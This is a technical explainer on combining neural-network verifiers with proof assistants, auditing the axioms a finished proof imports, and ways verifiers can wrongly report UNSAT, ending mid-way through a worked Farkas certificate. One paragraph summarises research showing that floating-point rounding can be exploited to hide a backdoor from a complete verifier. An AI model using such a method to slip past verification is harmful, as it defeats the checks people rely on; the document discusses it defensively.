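Most links between proof assistants and automated solvers put the specification language inside the assistant, so that one system holds both the program and its specification. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this is infeasible for neural networks. The training library PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to define trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported three and had trouble scaling. Daggitt adds that just writing down a network may crash the assistant, and that ψ can contain millions of variables when the inputs are images. Assistants also have no support for training networks or installing them on custom hardware. Any solution built inside one assistant would be useless to the others, and machine-learning engineers would probably refuse to work in it.

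Most of these are good reasons for keeping the language, the training and the search outside the proof assistant. Only the difficulty of representing a large network explains why the network has to be opaque, and that difficulty would largely disappear for a small controller, such as one that only had to approximate −2x₀ + x₁.

Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Users can't reason about the inside of the network, though the group knows of no practical case that requires it. The more serious drawback is that Vehicle's compiler becomes part of the trusted base, because it might translate ψ to mean different things in Marabou and Rocq. They consider this unlikely because the language is deliberately small and the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it.

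Users don't have to trust all of Vehicle's code equally. A bug in the training code may produce a bad network, but the verifier still checks that network. A bug in the code that writes the queries or the exported file is much worse, because Marabou could then correctly prove one statement while Rocq assumes another.

### What the translation theorem covers

One reason to trust the Vehicle compiler is a theorem about how it translates true-or-false expressions. Rocq and Agda distinguish a *Boolean*, which a program can compute, from a *proposition*, which needs a proof. The condition x ≤ 0 in an "if" has to be a Boolean, but a claim about every possible input to an opaque network has to be a proposition because the proof assistant cannot compute whether it is true. Vehicle uses one type for both to spare machine-learning users the distinction, so the compiler has to choose the right form each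 time.

It does so by giving operators such as "and" and "not" two versions, one for each form, and having the type-checker choose between them from context. If a user defines a function `neg` and applies it both inside an "if" and to a claim about the whole network, the compiler produces two functions, `negBool` and `negProp`.

The theorem states that if this translation succeeds on a well-typed specification, the result is also well-typed and differs from the original only in that each Boolean expression has been replaced by one or more expressions with the same meaning. The pen-and-paper proof is one paragraph long. It assumes that the type-checker, the constraint solver and the step that makes the specialised copies are sound, and these are the most complicated parts of the process. It also assumes that the two versions of each operator agree. In the published listing, the Boolean version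 of "implies" is "or", which gives the wrong answer when both sides are false. This mistake may be only in the paper and not in the code, but a pen-and-paper proof wouldn't reveal the difference.

The theorem applies only up to an intermediate language that all four exports share. It doesn't cover the separate Haskell function that then writes the text for each proof assistant, or the code that generates Marabou's queries.

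The car's exported files show why the last step matters, because the Agda and printed Rocq versions of `normalise` differ. The Agda version adds 4 to the reading and divides the sum by 8. The printed Rocq version has no brackets around the sum, so Rocq reads it as x + 4/8, or x + 0.5, and the axiom `safe` is about the wrong inputs. For network inputs of 0.125 and 0.875, which stand for readings of −3 and 3, the ψ that Marabou checks requires the output to be within 1.25 of 9, while the printed Rocq axiom requires it to be within 1.25 of 1.125. No output can meet both bounds, so if the file that Rocq loads has the same text, the axiom is false of every network that passes verification.

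The induction for the car would not expose the mistake. If the model of the car sends its readings through the same `normalise`, the proof needs only the combined behaviour of `normalise` and `controller`, which the axiom supplies however `normalise` is defined. But `normalise` has a full definition, so the user can easily test it directly by asking Rocq to prove that it maps −4 to 0 and 4 to 1. With the brackets missing, the values are −3.5 and 4.5, and the proof fails.

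## Auditing what a finished proof assumes

A reviewer of a finished proof must identify the statements the kernel accepted without proof and decide whether they are true of the machine. Proof assistants can usually list these statements in seconds. Judging them takes longer and involves files that the proof assistant never reads.

### Listing the axioms

In Rocq, the command `Print Assumptions`, followed by a theorem's name, looks up every name in the theorem's proof term, then every name in the proofs behind those names, and so on. It reports the names that have a type but no definition. Rocq normally seals a finished lemma so that its proof can't be unfolded in later proofs, but this search covers sealed proofs too, which the documentation in OCaml's *package rocq-runtime* describes as "bypassing kernel opacity". Wrapping an axiom in a lemma therefore doesn't hide it. If the search finds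 nothing, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context".

The word "opaque" has another meaning in these listings. The OCaml package *coq-serapi*, written for an older version of Rocq, sorts dependencies into variables, axioms, opaque constants and transparent constants. Its opaque constants are sealed lemmas, which have proofs. An opaque network has no definition, so `controller` is listed as an axiom.

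The list gives each axiom's statement but doesn't unfold the definitions in it. Neither does `Check`, which displays a term's type, according to Rocq's *vernacular commands*. For the car's `safe`, it displays only `forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x`. The reviewer still has to print `safeInput`, `safeOutput` and `normalise` and read them, because a missing pair of brackets in any of them changes the claim. The reviewer can also use `Search controller` to find the statements in scope that mention the network, including axioms that this theorem doesn't use.

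Rocq also has a separate checker, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`), which reads the compiled files in a fresh process and checks them again without the plugins used to build them. This protects against a faulty plugin or a doctored file. With the option `-o`, it prints the axioms of every library it loads, but not which theorem depends on which axiom. It shares much of its code with the kernel, so a bug in the logic could affect both.

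The other assistants have their own commands, with different blind spots:

| Assistant | What to run | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Print Assumptions` | Axioms, opaque networks and admitted lemmas behind one theorem | Premises of the theorem |
| Lean | `#print axioms` | Axioms behind one theorem, including one that marks unfinished proofs | Premises, and anything a program added without the kernel's check |
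| Isabelle | `thm_oracles` | Results that came from outside programs or skipped proofs | Axioms, premises and locale assumptions |
| Agda | The `--safe` flag | Modules that use postulates (Agda's axioms) or unsafe options | Premises, and which theorem uses which postulate |

An *oracle* in Isabelle is a function that can create theorems without using the kernel's rules, and Isabelle tags every theorem derived from one. Vehicle's Isabelle export uses a locale instead of an oracle, so `thm_oracles` doesn't show that a theorem depends on Marabou. The reviewer should instead print the theorem from outside the locale, where the imported property appears as an extra premise.

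Agda's `--safe` flag is a yes-or-no test of a module and everything it imports. The car's export fails because it declares `controller` as a postulate and begins with `--allow-exec`, which lets Agda run outside programs. The failure shows that the file assumes something, but to find out what, the reviewer has to search it for `postulate`, `--allow-exec` and calls to `checkSpecification`.

All four commands can give a clean result for a theorem that assumes the network behaves well. Such a theorem may depend on no verifier, but it doesn't establish anything about the trained network. The command has to be run on the corollary that applies the theorem to that network.

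### False axioms and inconsistent axioms

Suppose that someone defines a one-node network in Rocq and imports a slightly wrong bound on its output:

```
Definition f (x : R) := Rmax x 0.
Axiom f_below_1 : forall x, 0 <= x <= 1 -> f x < 1.
```

The function is ReLU, and the correct bound is f(x) ≤ 1. Putting x = 1 into the axiom gives f(1) < 1, but Rocq can also prove from the definition of `f` that f(1) = max(1, 0) = 1. Together these give 1 < 1, a contradiction from which a user can prove any statement, including that the car stays on the road with its controller switched off.

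If the first line is `Parameter f : R -> R.` instead, the same axiom can't introduce a contradiction. The function that always returns 0 satisfies it, so a user could replace `f` with that function throughout any proof and replace the axiom with a real proof. Any contradiction derived from the axiom would then become one in Rocq without it. For the same reason, the axiom can't prove any new statement that doesn't mention `f`. The theorems that do mention `f` are true of the zero function and every other function below 1 on that range. ReLU isn't one of these functions, so the theorems may be false of the network that actually runs.

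The same argument applies to the car. The formula −2x₀ + x₁ satisfies ψ, so assuming that an opaque `controller` satisfies ψ can't make the theory inconsistent, even if the installed network violates ψ. If no function satisfied the imported property, using an opaque name wouldn't prevent an inconsistency.

An inconsistent theory is worse in principle because it undermines theorems that have nothing to do with the network, but it is easier to discover. Anyone who suspects the bound can evaluate `f` at the edge of the region and derive the contradiction. With an opaque network, nothing done inside the assistant can expose the error, and the only test is to run the real network outside the assistant on sample inputs. That test can refute the axiom with one bad output, but it can't establish the axiom however many samples pass.

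Stating the property as a premise, or as an assumption of an Isabelle locale, avoids the inconsistency even when the network has a definition. A false premise only prevents anyone from applying the theorem to that network.

Two correct answers can also contradict each other. Suppose Marabou proves that one version of the car's controller outputs more than 0.2 when both readings are 0. After retraining, it proves that the new version outputs less than 0.1 for the same readings. Both networks may satisfy ψ, which allows a miss of up to 1.25. But if both facts become axioms about the single name `controller`, some number is both above 0.2 and below 0.1, and again everything is provable. This can happen when someone merges the exported files or pastes an old axiom into a new file. Importing both files doesn't normally cause it, because each file declares its own `controller` and Rocq keeps the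 two apart.

Axioms from different versions of a network can also be consistent and still wrong. One version of a dosing network might respect the concentration limit but sometimes output a negative dose, while the next never outputs a negative dose but exceeds the limit. The axioms "respects the limit" and "never negative" are consistent because some function has both properties, but neither network does. Rocq can't detect this, so the reviewer has to list every axiom about the network's name and check that they all come from verification runs on files with the same hash.

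### The vancomycin proof

The drug-dosing proof by Daggitt and colleagues is a good case for such an audit because it is large and its exported axioms are published. Its network takes the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs. It has roughly 9,000 weights and constants if every layer is fully connected. The Rocq file represents the whole network with one line that declares a function named `pk`.

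The exported formulas imply that a dose D contributes this much to the concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D · Ka / (Vd · (Ka − Ke)) · (e^(−Ke·t) − e^(−Ka·t))

Ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, Ke is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and Vd is a volume that converts a dose into a concentration. The exported values are Ka = 4.5, Ke = 3.5 and Vd = 10, with a limit of 30 and one dose every 2 units of time. Each dose's contribution starts at zero, peaks after ln(Ka/Ke)/(Ka − Ke), about 0.25, and then decays. The peak comes well before the next dose, as the proof requires. Rocq has to confirm this because Vehicle can't.

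Unlike the car's next state, which depends only on its present state, a patient's drug concentration depends on every earlier dose. The theorem `doses_safe` therefore covers the whole sequence of doses, for any number of doses n and any time t. Its only premise about the network is ψ, which requires the peak of the new dose to fit under the limit at every concentration from 0 to the limit.

The proof is about 1,200 lines long and draws on some 200 named items from Rocq's mathematical libraries. The group also had to prove a new lemma about derivatives of maxima, which they contributed to the library MathComp Analysis. They needed it because the model uses a maximum to exclude the negative values that the formula gives before a dose has been given, and a maximum may have no derivative where its two arguments are equal.

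The kernel checks all of this, but it doesn't check whether the model fits the patient. A reviewer should ask about the variable `initial`, which can be anything from 0 to the limit. The published proof sketch treats the case of no doses as trivial because the concentration is then always 0. If `initial` is the drug already in the patient's blood, the reviewer should find out where the total accounts for it.

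### Sorting the nine axioms

Besides the opaque `pk`, the exported file contains nine axioms:

| Axiom | Statement with the exported values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| `Ka_pos` | 0 < 4.5 | Arithmetic |
| `Ke_pos` | 0 < 3.5 | Arithmetic |
| `Ke_n_Ka` | 4.5 ≠ 3.5 | Arithmetic |
| `Vd_pos` | 0 < 10 | Arithmetic |
| `C_safe_pos` | 0 < 30 | Arithmetic |
| `ttd_pos` | 0 < 2 | Arithmetic |
| `safeFar` | At concentrations from 0 to 29.7, the total stays below 30 | Marabou |
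| `safeNear` | At concentrations from 29.7 to 30, the dose is below 0.001 | Marabou |
| `nonNeg` | At concentrations from 0 to 30, the dose is above 0 | Marabou |

The six arithmetic facts were in the specification to catch bad parameters, such as equal rates, which would make the formula divide by zero. They became axioms because the user marked them `@property`, and Vehicle's default export treats every such declaration the same way as ψ.

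Of the nine axioms, only these six concern things Rocq can evaluate. If someone set both rates to 4 and exported the file without checking the properties first, the axiom `Ke_n_Ka` would be 4 ≠ 4. Rocq can prove that 4 = 4, so the theory would be inconsistent. There is no reason to take this risk, because Rocq can prove such facts itself. The generated file carries a warning against editing it by hand, so the user should prove the six as lemmas in a separate file and use those. If the final theorem then no longer depends on the six axioms, `Print Assumptions` will not list them.

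The three results from Marabou can't cause a contradiction, even if they are false of the trained network, because a function that always returned a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy all of them. Supporting them requires evidence about the trained network, including at least the verifier's log and a hash of the network file.

A listing for the full proof should also contain a few axioms from the libraries. MathComp Analysis assumes some standard principles of classical mathematics, such as that two functions with equal values everywhere are equal. Rocq's real numbers rely on similar assumptions. CoqInterval, a library that proves numerical bounds, may add entries for machine arithmetic. These library entries stay much the same from one project to the next, so a reviewer can keep a list of the usual ones and look only for additions.

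### Whether the axioms imply the premise

To apply `doses_safe` to the trained network, someone has to derive its premise from the three Marabou results.

The printed theorem uses a simplified network whose only input is the concentration, while `pk` has five inputs. The axioms cover only temperatures from 36.5 to 40, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100, so they exclude a patient who weighs 110 kilograms. The lower limit on white cells is a bigger problem because, if the count is in the usual unit of thousands per microlitre, healthy people are often below 7.5, and a patient who recovers during treatment could leave the region that Marabou checked. Any corollary about `pk` needs these ranges as extra premises, and someone has to ensure that the device enforces them.

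Within those ranges, `safeFar` works for concentrations up to 29.7. It replaces the exponentials with fractions that overestimate the peak of a dose by about 0.1%, so if the estimated total is below 30, the true total is too.

The derivation fails in the last 1%, because the premise requires a dose of zero at a concentration of exactly 30 and `nonNeg` rules that out. The constant `eps` (0.001) appears only in `safeNear`, as the upper limit on the dose, and nothing in the exported file turns "below 0.001" into "zero". Giving the verifier a slightly lower limit would leave room for the tiny excess, but the premise as printed would still fail at the limit itself.

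Daggitt and colleagues print the unadapted specification in the body of the paper. It requires only that the dose be at least zero and the total be at most the limit. A network could satisfy both requirements, and together they would be enough for the premise. The gap is between that specification and the exported file.

One repair is to add a rule to the ordinary software around the network that gives no dose above a concentration of 29.7. The function in the theorem is then the network together with this rule. `safeFar` and `nonNeg` give the premise up to 29.7, and above that the added peak is zero, so `safeNear` and `eps` are no longer needed. The real device would also have to contain the rule.

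The gap doesn't suggest that patients would receive overdoses. With the exported rates, less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, so if treatment starts with no drug in the blood, the network should never have to compute a dose at a concentration near 30. A proof that used this rate of decay could avoid the problem at the limit, but the published induction uses only the fact that the concentration from earlier doses keeps falling.

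### A swapped pair of rates

The command printed in the paper sets Ka to 3.5 and Ke to 4.5, but the exported file has these values swapped. This may be only a misprint, but it could be serious if Marabou ran with the values in the command.

The Rocq proof uses CoqInterval's `interval` tactic to confirm that the two exponentials lie between the fractions in the exported file. The elimination exponential is about 0.41495, between the bounds 0.4149 and 0.415. The absorption exponential is about 0.32274, between 0.3227 and 0.3228.

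If someone swapped the rates in the Rocq file but not the fractions, `interval` would fail, because the exponential for elimination would drop to about 0.3227, far below its stated lower bound of 0.4149. If they swapped the fractions too, every inequality would be true again and `interval` would succeed, but the file would describe a different drug.

`interval` also can't detect a mismatch between the Rocq file and Marabou's queries, because it sees only the Rocq file. Suppose that the exported file is right but Marabou received the swapped rates. The damage depends on which fractions it received:

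- *Swapped fractions.* The query would underestimate the peak of each dose, since the true peak is 9/7 of the one for the swapped rates. At a concentration of 0, Marabou could approve a dose of about 928, whose true peak would be about 38.5 on a limit of 30.
- *The exported fractions.* The specification has a separate formula for the case where Ka is less than Ke. With these values, the term for the new dose becomes −0.032 times the dose. A larger dose would then appear to lower the concentration, and every network that never gives a negative dose would pass, however much it gave.

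In both cases, Rocq would still accept the exported axioms and the 1,200-line proof. Matching hashes of the network and the specification wouldn't rule out a mismatch either, because the user supplies the rates separately. A reviewer should compare the parameters in the original verification command with the constants in the exported file. If the command is missing or the values differ, the simplest remedy is to run Marabou again with the exported values.

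## How a verifier can wrongly report that a property holds

An UNSAT answer is false when the network has a counterexample but some stage of verification misses it. Unlike a false SAT answer, it comes with no input that anyone could run through the network to expose the error. Isac and colleagues noted in 2022 that several errors had already been found in verification tools.

"False" here means false for the network as a mathematical function, with exact weights and exact sums. The program in the car uses rounded arithmetic, so it may differ from that function, but that is a separate problem.

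### Reading the model file

Verifiers usually read networks from ONNX files. The training software converts its network f into such a file, and the verifier analyses the result, which Cordeiro and colleagues call f\* to stress that it may not equal f. ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence without a formula, and for other operators it refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. The developers of two verifiers could therefore interpret the same file differently, each with some justification.

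For example, a parser might ignore a flag in the file that means a layer's weight matrix should be transposed. Suppose the layer has two inputs and two nodes, which should compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂. Without the transpose, they would compute x₁ and x₂ − x₁. Because the matrix is square, its dimensions are the same either way, so the verifier would continue and prove properties of the wrong network. If the numbers of inputs and nodes differed, the mismatched dimensions would probably stop the program. The hash in Vehicle's verification cache doesn't help, because it identifies the bytes in the file, not how a program interprets them.

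*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports a possible symptom of such errors. Competitors had to submit the network's output with each counterexample, but for some tools and queries this output was missing or differed from what ONNX Runtime computed. The organisers discarded the submitted outputs and judged only the inputs. Some of the differences may have been due to rounding or formatting, but a tool that misread the network would also produce them. The comparison was possible only for SAT answers. For an UNSAT answer, a user can make a similar comparison by fixing the inputs to a single point, having the verifier compute the output there, and checking it against ONNX Runtime's. A few hundred such points would expose most parsing errors.

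### Compiling the specification

When Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed VNN-LIB, the standard query format, in 2025, it had no formally defined syntax or semantics, so nobody could prove that a tool read or wrote it correctly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) aims to give the format rigorous foundations.

The queries can also be too long for anyone to read. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness, the property that small changes to a picture don't change the network's output much. It takes one line to state in mathematics but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB.

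A missing case in the query is harder to notice. For a classifier with ten classes, a VNN-COMP robustness query has to describe a violation as nine cases joined by "or", one for each wrong class that could win. If a compiler dropped the case for 8, the verifier could correctly return UNSAT for the remaining cases even though changing one pixel makes the network classify a 3 as an 8.

The missing brackets in the printed Rocq version of the car's `normalise` may be a translation error, but they aren't enough to blame the exporter. The listing's other formulas have their brackets, and the Imandra export of Daggitt and colleagues divides the whole sum, as the Agda one does. The slip may have happened while somebody was preparing the text, and anyone who wants to know should export the file and look. If an exported file did contain x + 4/8 in place of (x + 4)/8, the error would have these effects:

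- Readings between −3.25 and 3.25 would become network inputs between −2.75 and 3.75. With two inputs, the axiom would cover an area 64 times as large as the one Marabou examined.
- Inside the verified area, the axiom would require y + 2z₀ − z₁ to be within 1.25 of 0.5. For about 56% of the input pairs in that area, no output meets both this condition and the real ψ.

The same mistake in the queries would be much easier to catch. No network that satisfies the real ψ could pass them, so Marabou would return SAT and somebody would investigate. This is fairly typical, because engineers train the network to fit the right formula, so a wrong one tends to fail. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a query easier to pass, such as a missing case, a region that is too small, or a lower bound above the upper bound. In the last case no input is allowed, so every property holds.

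Users can test for this by asking the verifier to prove a property they know is false. If the car's network misses by 0.8 at some pair of readings, replacing 1.25 with 0.79 in the specification must produce SAT, and UNSAT means there is an error somewhere in the chain. The test is most useful with points near the corners of the region, and with one miss on each side, because each of the car's two queries covers only one side.

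### Preprocessing

Before the search begins, most verifiers compute a lower and an upper bound for every node. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is below zero, the ReLU is inactive for every allowed input, and the verifier can drop the active case. This saves a lot of work, but if a bound is too tight, the verifier drops cases that can occur, and the search never checks them.

In the toy query from the first section, the input bounds put b₁ between 1 and 4. Suppose a faulty preprocessor recorded an upper bound of 0.5. No allowed input gives a b₁ that small, so the linear equations would contradict the bounds, and the verifier would return UNSAT whatever range of outputs the user asked about. It could "prove" that the output is never 0, although the output is 0 for every allowed input.

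Isac and colleagues add this same bound to their printed version of the example, as one of several extra restrictions. It does not change the result there, because the query is UNSAT without it too. But the paper then splits cases on the query even though the bound already settles it, which shows how easily a reader can miss an impossible bound.

### Rounding during the search

A verifier based on linear programming repeatedly adds multiples of some equations to others. It rounds each result to about 16 significant digits in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, or about 7 in 32-bit. Isac and colleagues warn that the accumulated rounding errors can compromise soundness.

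The direction of the rounding matters more than its size. Suppose the true upper bound on a ReLU's input is 0.004 and a program keeps two decimals. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.00, so the program treats the ReLU as never active. If the next layer multiplies this node's output by 500, the program misses a change of up to 2 in the result. Rounding up gives 0.01, which is less accurate but keeps the active case. A verifier that always rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down stays sound, but its bounds are looser and it usually runs more slowly. PyTorch, on which α,β-CROWN runs, rounds to the nearest value.

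In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They built networks for which the robustness it computed differed radically from the real robustness. These networks combine very large and very small numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes out as 1, so a program that reorders a sum can lose a term that matters. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use this method to hide a backdoor in an ordinary network without the verifier detecting it. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they cautioned that other numerical attacks were possible.

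Normal training is unlikely to produce such weights, so the result is little guide to how often honest users get a false UNSAT. It matters a lot if the network's supplier would benefit from passing verification. In that case, someone should at least check the range of the weights before trusting a floating-point verifier.

### Tolerances and strict inequalities

Optimisation software usually stops when its answer is close enough. Suppose a verifier uses an optimiser to find the car network's largest miss, and the optimiser may stop within one part in ten thousand. The optimiser might return 1.24999 as the largest miss it has found and 1.2501 as an upper bound on all misses. If the verifier compares 1.24999 with 1.25, it will report that the property holds, although a miss of 1.25005 may exist. Comparing the upper bound with 1.25 would show that the result is still inconclusive.

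Strict inequalities cause a related problem. The car's ψ requires the miss to be strictly below 1.25, so a violation is "at least 1.25", which verifiers can express directly. If ψ had said "at most 1.25", a violation would be "more than 1.25". A tool without strict inequalities has two ways to write this:

- It can search for "at least 1.25". This adds the harmless case of exactly 1.25 and may produce a false SAT, but any UNSAT is still right.
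- It can search for "at least 1.250001". This avoids the false SAT but ignores every miss between the two numbers, so an UNSAT may be false.

For the car, asking the verifier for a slightly tighter bound than the proof needs, such as 1.24, would deal with ordinary tolerances and probably ordinary rounding. It wouldn't help with a misread file or a deleted case.

### Plain bugs

Even a verifier with a sound method and careful arithmetic can have programming mistakes. During VNN-COMP 2024, the team behind α,β-CROWN found that the competition version of Marabou, which placed third that year, was unsound on a set of vision transformers. On these networks, Marabou computed bounds by abstract interpretation and then passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report "Infeasible", equivalent to UNSAT, for queries where the teams expected counterexamples. Brix and colleagues don't establish whether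 the fault was in Gurobi or in the constraints it received, and Marabou's developers were still investigating when their report came out.

The affected networks contain softmax and products of variables. A small ReLU controller has neither, so this bug is weak evidence against Marabou's answer for the car. But the bug was discovered only because a rival team noticed it, and a user who ran Marabou alone would have seen an ordinary UNSAT.

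Verifiers have given incorrect results in other cases too. In *DelBugV* (2023), Elsaleh and Katz worked with four verifiers that had done so at VNN-COMP 2021. Their tool takes a query that a verifier gets wrong and keeps simplifying the network as long as the wrong answer persists. It shrank some queries by as much as 99%, which makes the bug much easier to find. In most cases, it needs a second verifier to identify which answers are wrong.

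Competitions have trouble detecting wrong UNSAT answers because they generally don't know the right ones. SoundnessBench, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), addresses this by using networks with known counterexamples. Several members of the group also develop α,β-CROWN. They train each network so that a chosen input violates the property but is hard for the usual attack methods to find. Any UNSAT answer on such a network is then certainly wrong, even when no other tool can find the counterexample. The benchmark covers several architectures, activation functions, input sizes and perturbation sizes. It exposed bugs in leading verifiers as well as bugs that the group had inserted on purpose.

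### What an error rate says about one answer

VNN-COMP penalizes wrong answers more heavily than it did in 2022, but its scoring still tolerates many errors. A tool that answers 16 queries and gets one wrong breaks even, with 150 points gained and 150 lost. A false UNSAT earns 10 points unless a rival finds a valid counterexample. If rivals find them for only half of a tool's false UNSATs, the tool breaks even on average with one wrong answer in eight. A high score therefore doesn't imply an error rate low enough for a safety case.

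A record with no known errors is also limited evidence that a verifier is reliable. If 300 of its UNSAT answers are checked and all are correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million such checks, all with correct results. The record may also come from a different version of the software than the one being used. α,β-CROWN's developers publish their competition version separately and tell users to use the main version for all other purposes.

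SoundnessBench measures how often a verifier returns UNSAT when the property is false. A reviewer wants to know how often the property is false when the verifier returns UNSAT, and this also depends on how good the networks are. Suppose a verifier wrongly returns UNSAT for 2% of false properties and correctly returns it for 90% of true ones:

| Out of 1,000 properties | False UNSATs | True UNSATs | Share of UNSATs that are false |
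|---|---|---|---|
| 200 are false | 4 | 720 | 0.6% |
| 800 are false | 16 | 180 | 8% |

The verifier is the same in both rows, but its UNSATs are about 15 times as likely to be false in the second.

Retraining can make a wrong UNSAT more likely. Engineers who get SAT usually change the network and try again until they get UNSAT. If none of their networks satisfies ψ and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly reported UNSAT, the chance of at least one wrong UNSAT in 35 attempts is just over half. The proof imports only the last answer, so a reviewer should ask how many networks the team tried and whether the counterexamples became rarer or smaller over those attempts.

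All of these rates are averages over many queries. Most bugs are deterministic, so if the car's network triggers one, running Marabou again will usually produce the same false UNSAT. Supporting that answer requires evidence about that specific query, such as a certificate or an independent check.

### Agreement between two verifiers

The obvious way to check a verifier's result independently is to run a second verifier. If each wrongly accepts 1% of false properties and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 0.01%. But if half of each verifier's errors come from a shared cause, both accept about 0.5%, so the second run only halves the risk. How much the second verifier helps therefore depends mainly on what it has in common with the first.

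Brix and colleagues describe the tools that teams submitted in 2024, including these:

| Tool | Main method | Outside software |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with case splits | PyTorch and CUDA, with Gurobi for some benchmarks |
| Marabou | Constraint solving with abstract interpretation | Gurobi as an option |
| nnenum | Star sets (shapes described by linear constraints) | GLPK, with Gurobi as an option |
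| NNV | Star sets | MATLAB |

If Marabou and α,β-CROWN both use Gurobi for a query, a fault in Gurobi could make both report a wrong result. Running nnenum with GLPK, a different linear-programming solver, avoids that. Tools also share methods. In 2024, nnenum's developers added bounds similar to those of CROWN and of DeepPoly, an abstract-interpretation method, and Marabou used DeepPoly-style bounds on the vision transformers. A mistake in a published formula could therefore appear in several tools whose developers share no code. Floating-point rounding is shared even more widely, since a weight that is rounded away when added to 10¹⁶ in one 64-bit program may well be rounded away in another.

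Both runs share every step before the verifiers start. If the conversion to ONNX changed the network, both tools analyse the changed one. If the compiled query allows no inputs, both should return UNSAT. CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language, can send one specification to many verifiers through VNN-LIB. This is convenient for finding bugs in the verifiers, but it can't expose a mistake in the specification or in the shared part of the translation. Writing the second query by hand from ψ, rather than from the compiler's output, tests much more of the chain.

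For the car, this takes extra work because the queries mix inputs and outputs in one inequality, which some tools don't accept. The user can add 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y to the ONNX file as a new output and put limits on that output alone. The edit may introduce mistakes, so the user should compare the old and new files on sample inputs.

Disagreement between two verifiers is more informative than agreement. If the second verifier returns SAT, the user can run the network on its counterexample to see which verifier was wrong, unless the output is very close to the boundary. If the second verifier times out, the user learns nothing about the first one's answer.

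A controller with only two inputs also allows a check that uses no verifier. The user can compute the miss on a grid of readings spaced 0.01 apart, which takes 651 × 651 = 423,801 runs of the network. Every pair of readings in the region is then within 0.005 of a grid point in each coordinate. If the weights guarantee that the miss changes by at most 10 times the larger change in the two readings, no miss can exceed the largest one on the grid by more than 0.05. If the largest on the grid were 1.15, every miss would be at most 1.20, apart from rounding. The factor of 10 needs its own proof. To get such a factor, the user can find the largest sum of absolute weights into any node of each layer, multiply these sums together, and then allow for the rescaling and for the 2x₀ − x₁ in the miss. For a deep network, the result is often too large to be useful. The number of runs also grows exponentially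 with the number of inputs. The vancomycin network has five inputs, so a grid with only 100 values for each would take ten billion runs.

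## How a proof certificate for a neural network works

The certificate that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou is a *proof tree* that follows the structure of Marabou's search. The tree branches wherever Marabou split a query on a ReLU. Wherever Marabou ruled out a case, the tree contains a short reason, usually a *Farkas vector*, which is a list of numbers that combines the linear constraints of that case into an obvious contradiction. A checker follows the branches and does some simple arithmetic, without having to search or reconstruct the reasons for Marabou's splits.

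### The Farkas lemma

Within one case, the verifier has either fixed each ReLU or set it aside, so only linear equations and bounds remain. The equations have the form A·V = 0, where V is a column of all the variables and A has one row for each equation. The bounds are l ≤ V ≤ u. A constant, such as the 3 in b = x + 3, becomes an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds are both 3.

Let w be a list with one number for each equation. Multiplying every equation by its number and adding the results gives a single equation, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, whose left side is w·A·V. Provided no lower bound is above its upper bound, the Farkas lemma in this form is:

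> The constraints A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u have no solution V if and only if there is a vector w such that w·A·V < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

A checker needs only the "if" direction, which has a short proof:

1. Suppose some V satisfied the equations and the bounds.
2. Since A·V = 0, w·A·V would be 0.
3. Since V is within the bounds, w·A·V would be negative, which is impossible for a number that equals 0.

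The checker can test whether w works by computing the largest value of the sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, without trying every V. The sum is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each one with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If that largest value is negative, the case is impossible.

The "only if" direction guarantees that every impossible linear case has a certificate with just one number per equation. Marabou needs little extra computation to get w. Simplex, its linear-programming algorithm, adds multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou only has to record what multiple of each original equation went into the one that failed.

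### The toy network's three leaves

The toy query from the first section asks whether inputs with 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 can give an output with 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. With everything moved to one side, the network's equations are:

- Equation 1: x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- Equation 2: −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
- Equation 3: f₂ − y = 0

The two ReLUs, f₁ = max(b₁, 0) and f₂ = max(b₂, 0), are not linear, so A does not include them. The proof tree of Isac and colleagues splits on the first ReLU, then on the second in the branch where the first is active.

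If the first ReLU is inactive, then b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. The vector for this leaf, w = (−1, 0, 0), reverses the signs in equation 1 and drops the other equations, which gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0. The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it can't be 0.

If the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, then f₂ ≤ 0, but f₂ also equals y, so it must be at least 0.25. The certificate records f₂ as a variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound. A vector would also work, because equation 3 alone gives f₂ − y, which must equal 0 but is at most −0.25.

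If both are active, the split adds b₂ ≥ 0 and two more equations: b₁ − f₁ = 0 (equation 4) and b₂ − f₂ = 0 (equation 5). The vector is w = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0):

| Equation | Multiplier | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2b₁ |
| 2 | 1 | −2f₁ − b₂ |
| 4 | −2 | −2b₁ + 2f₁ |
| Total | | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ |

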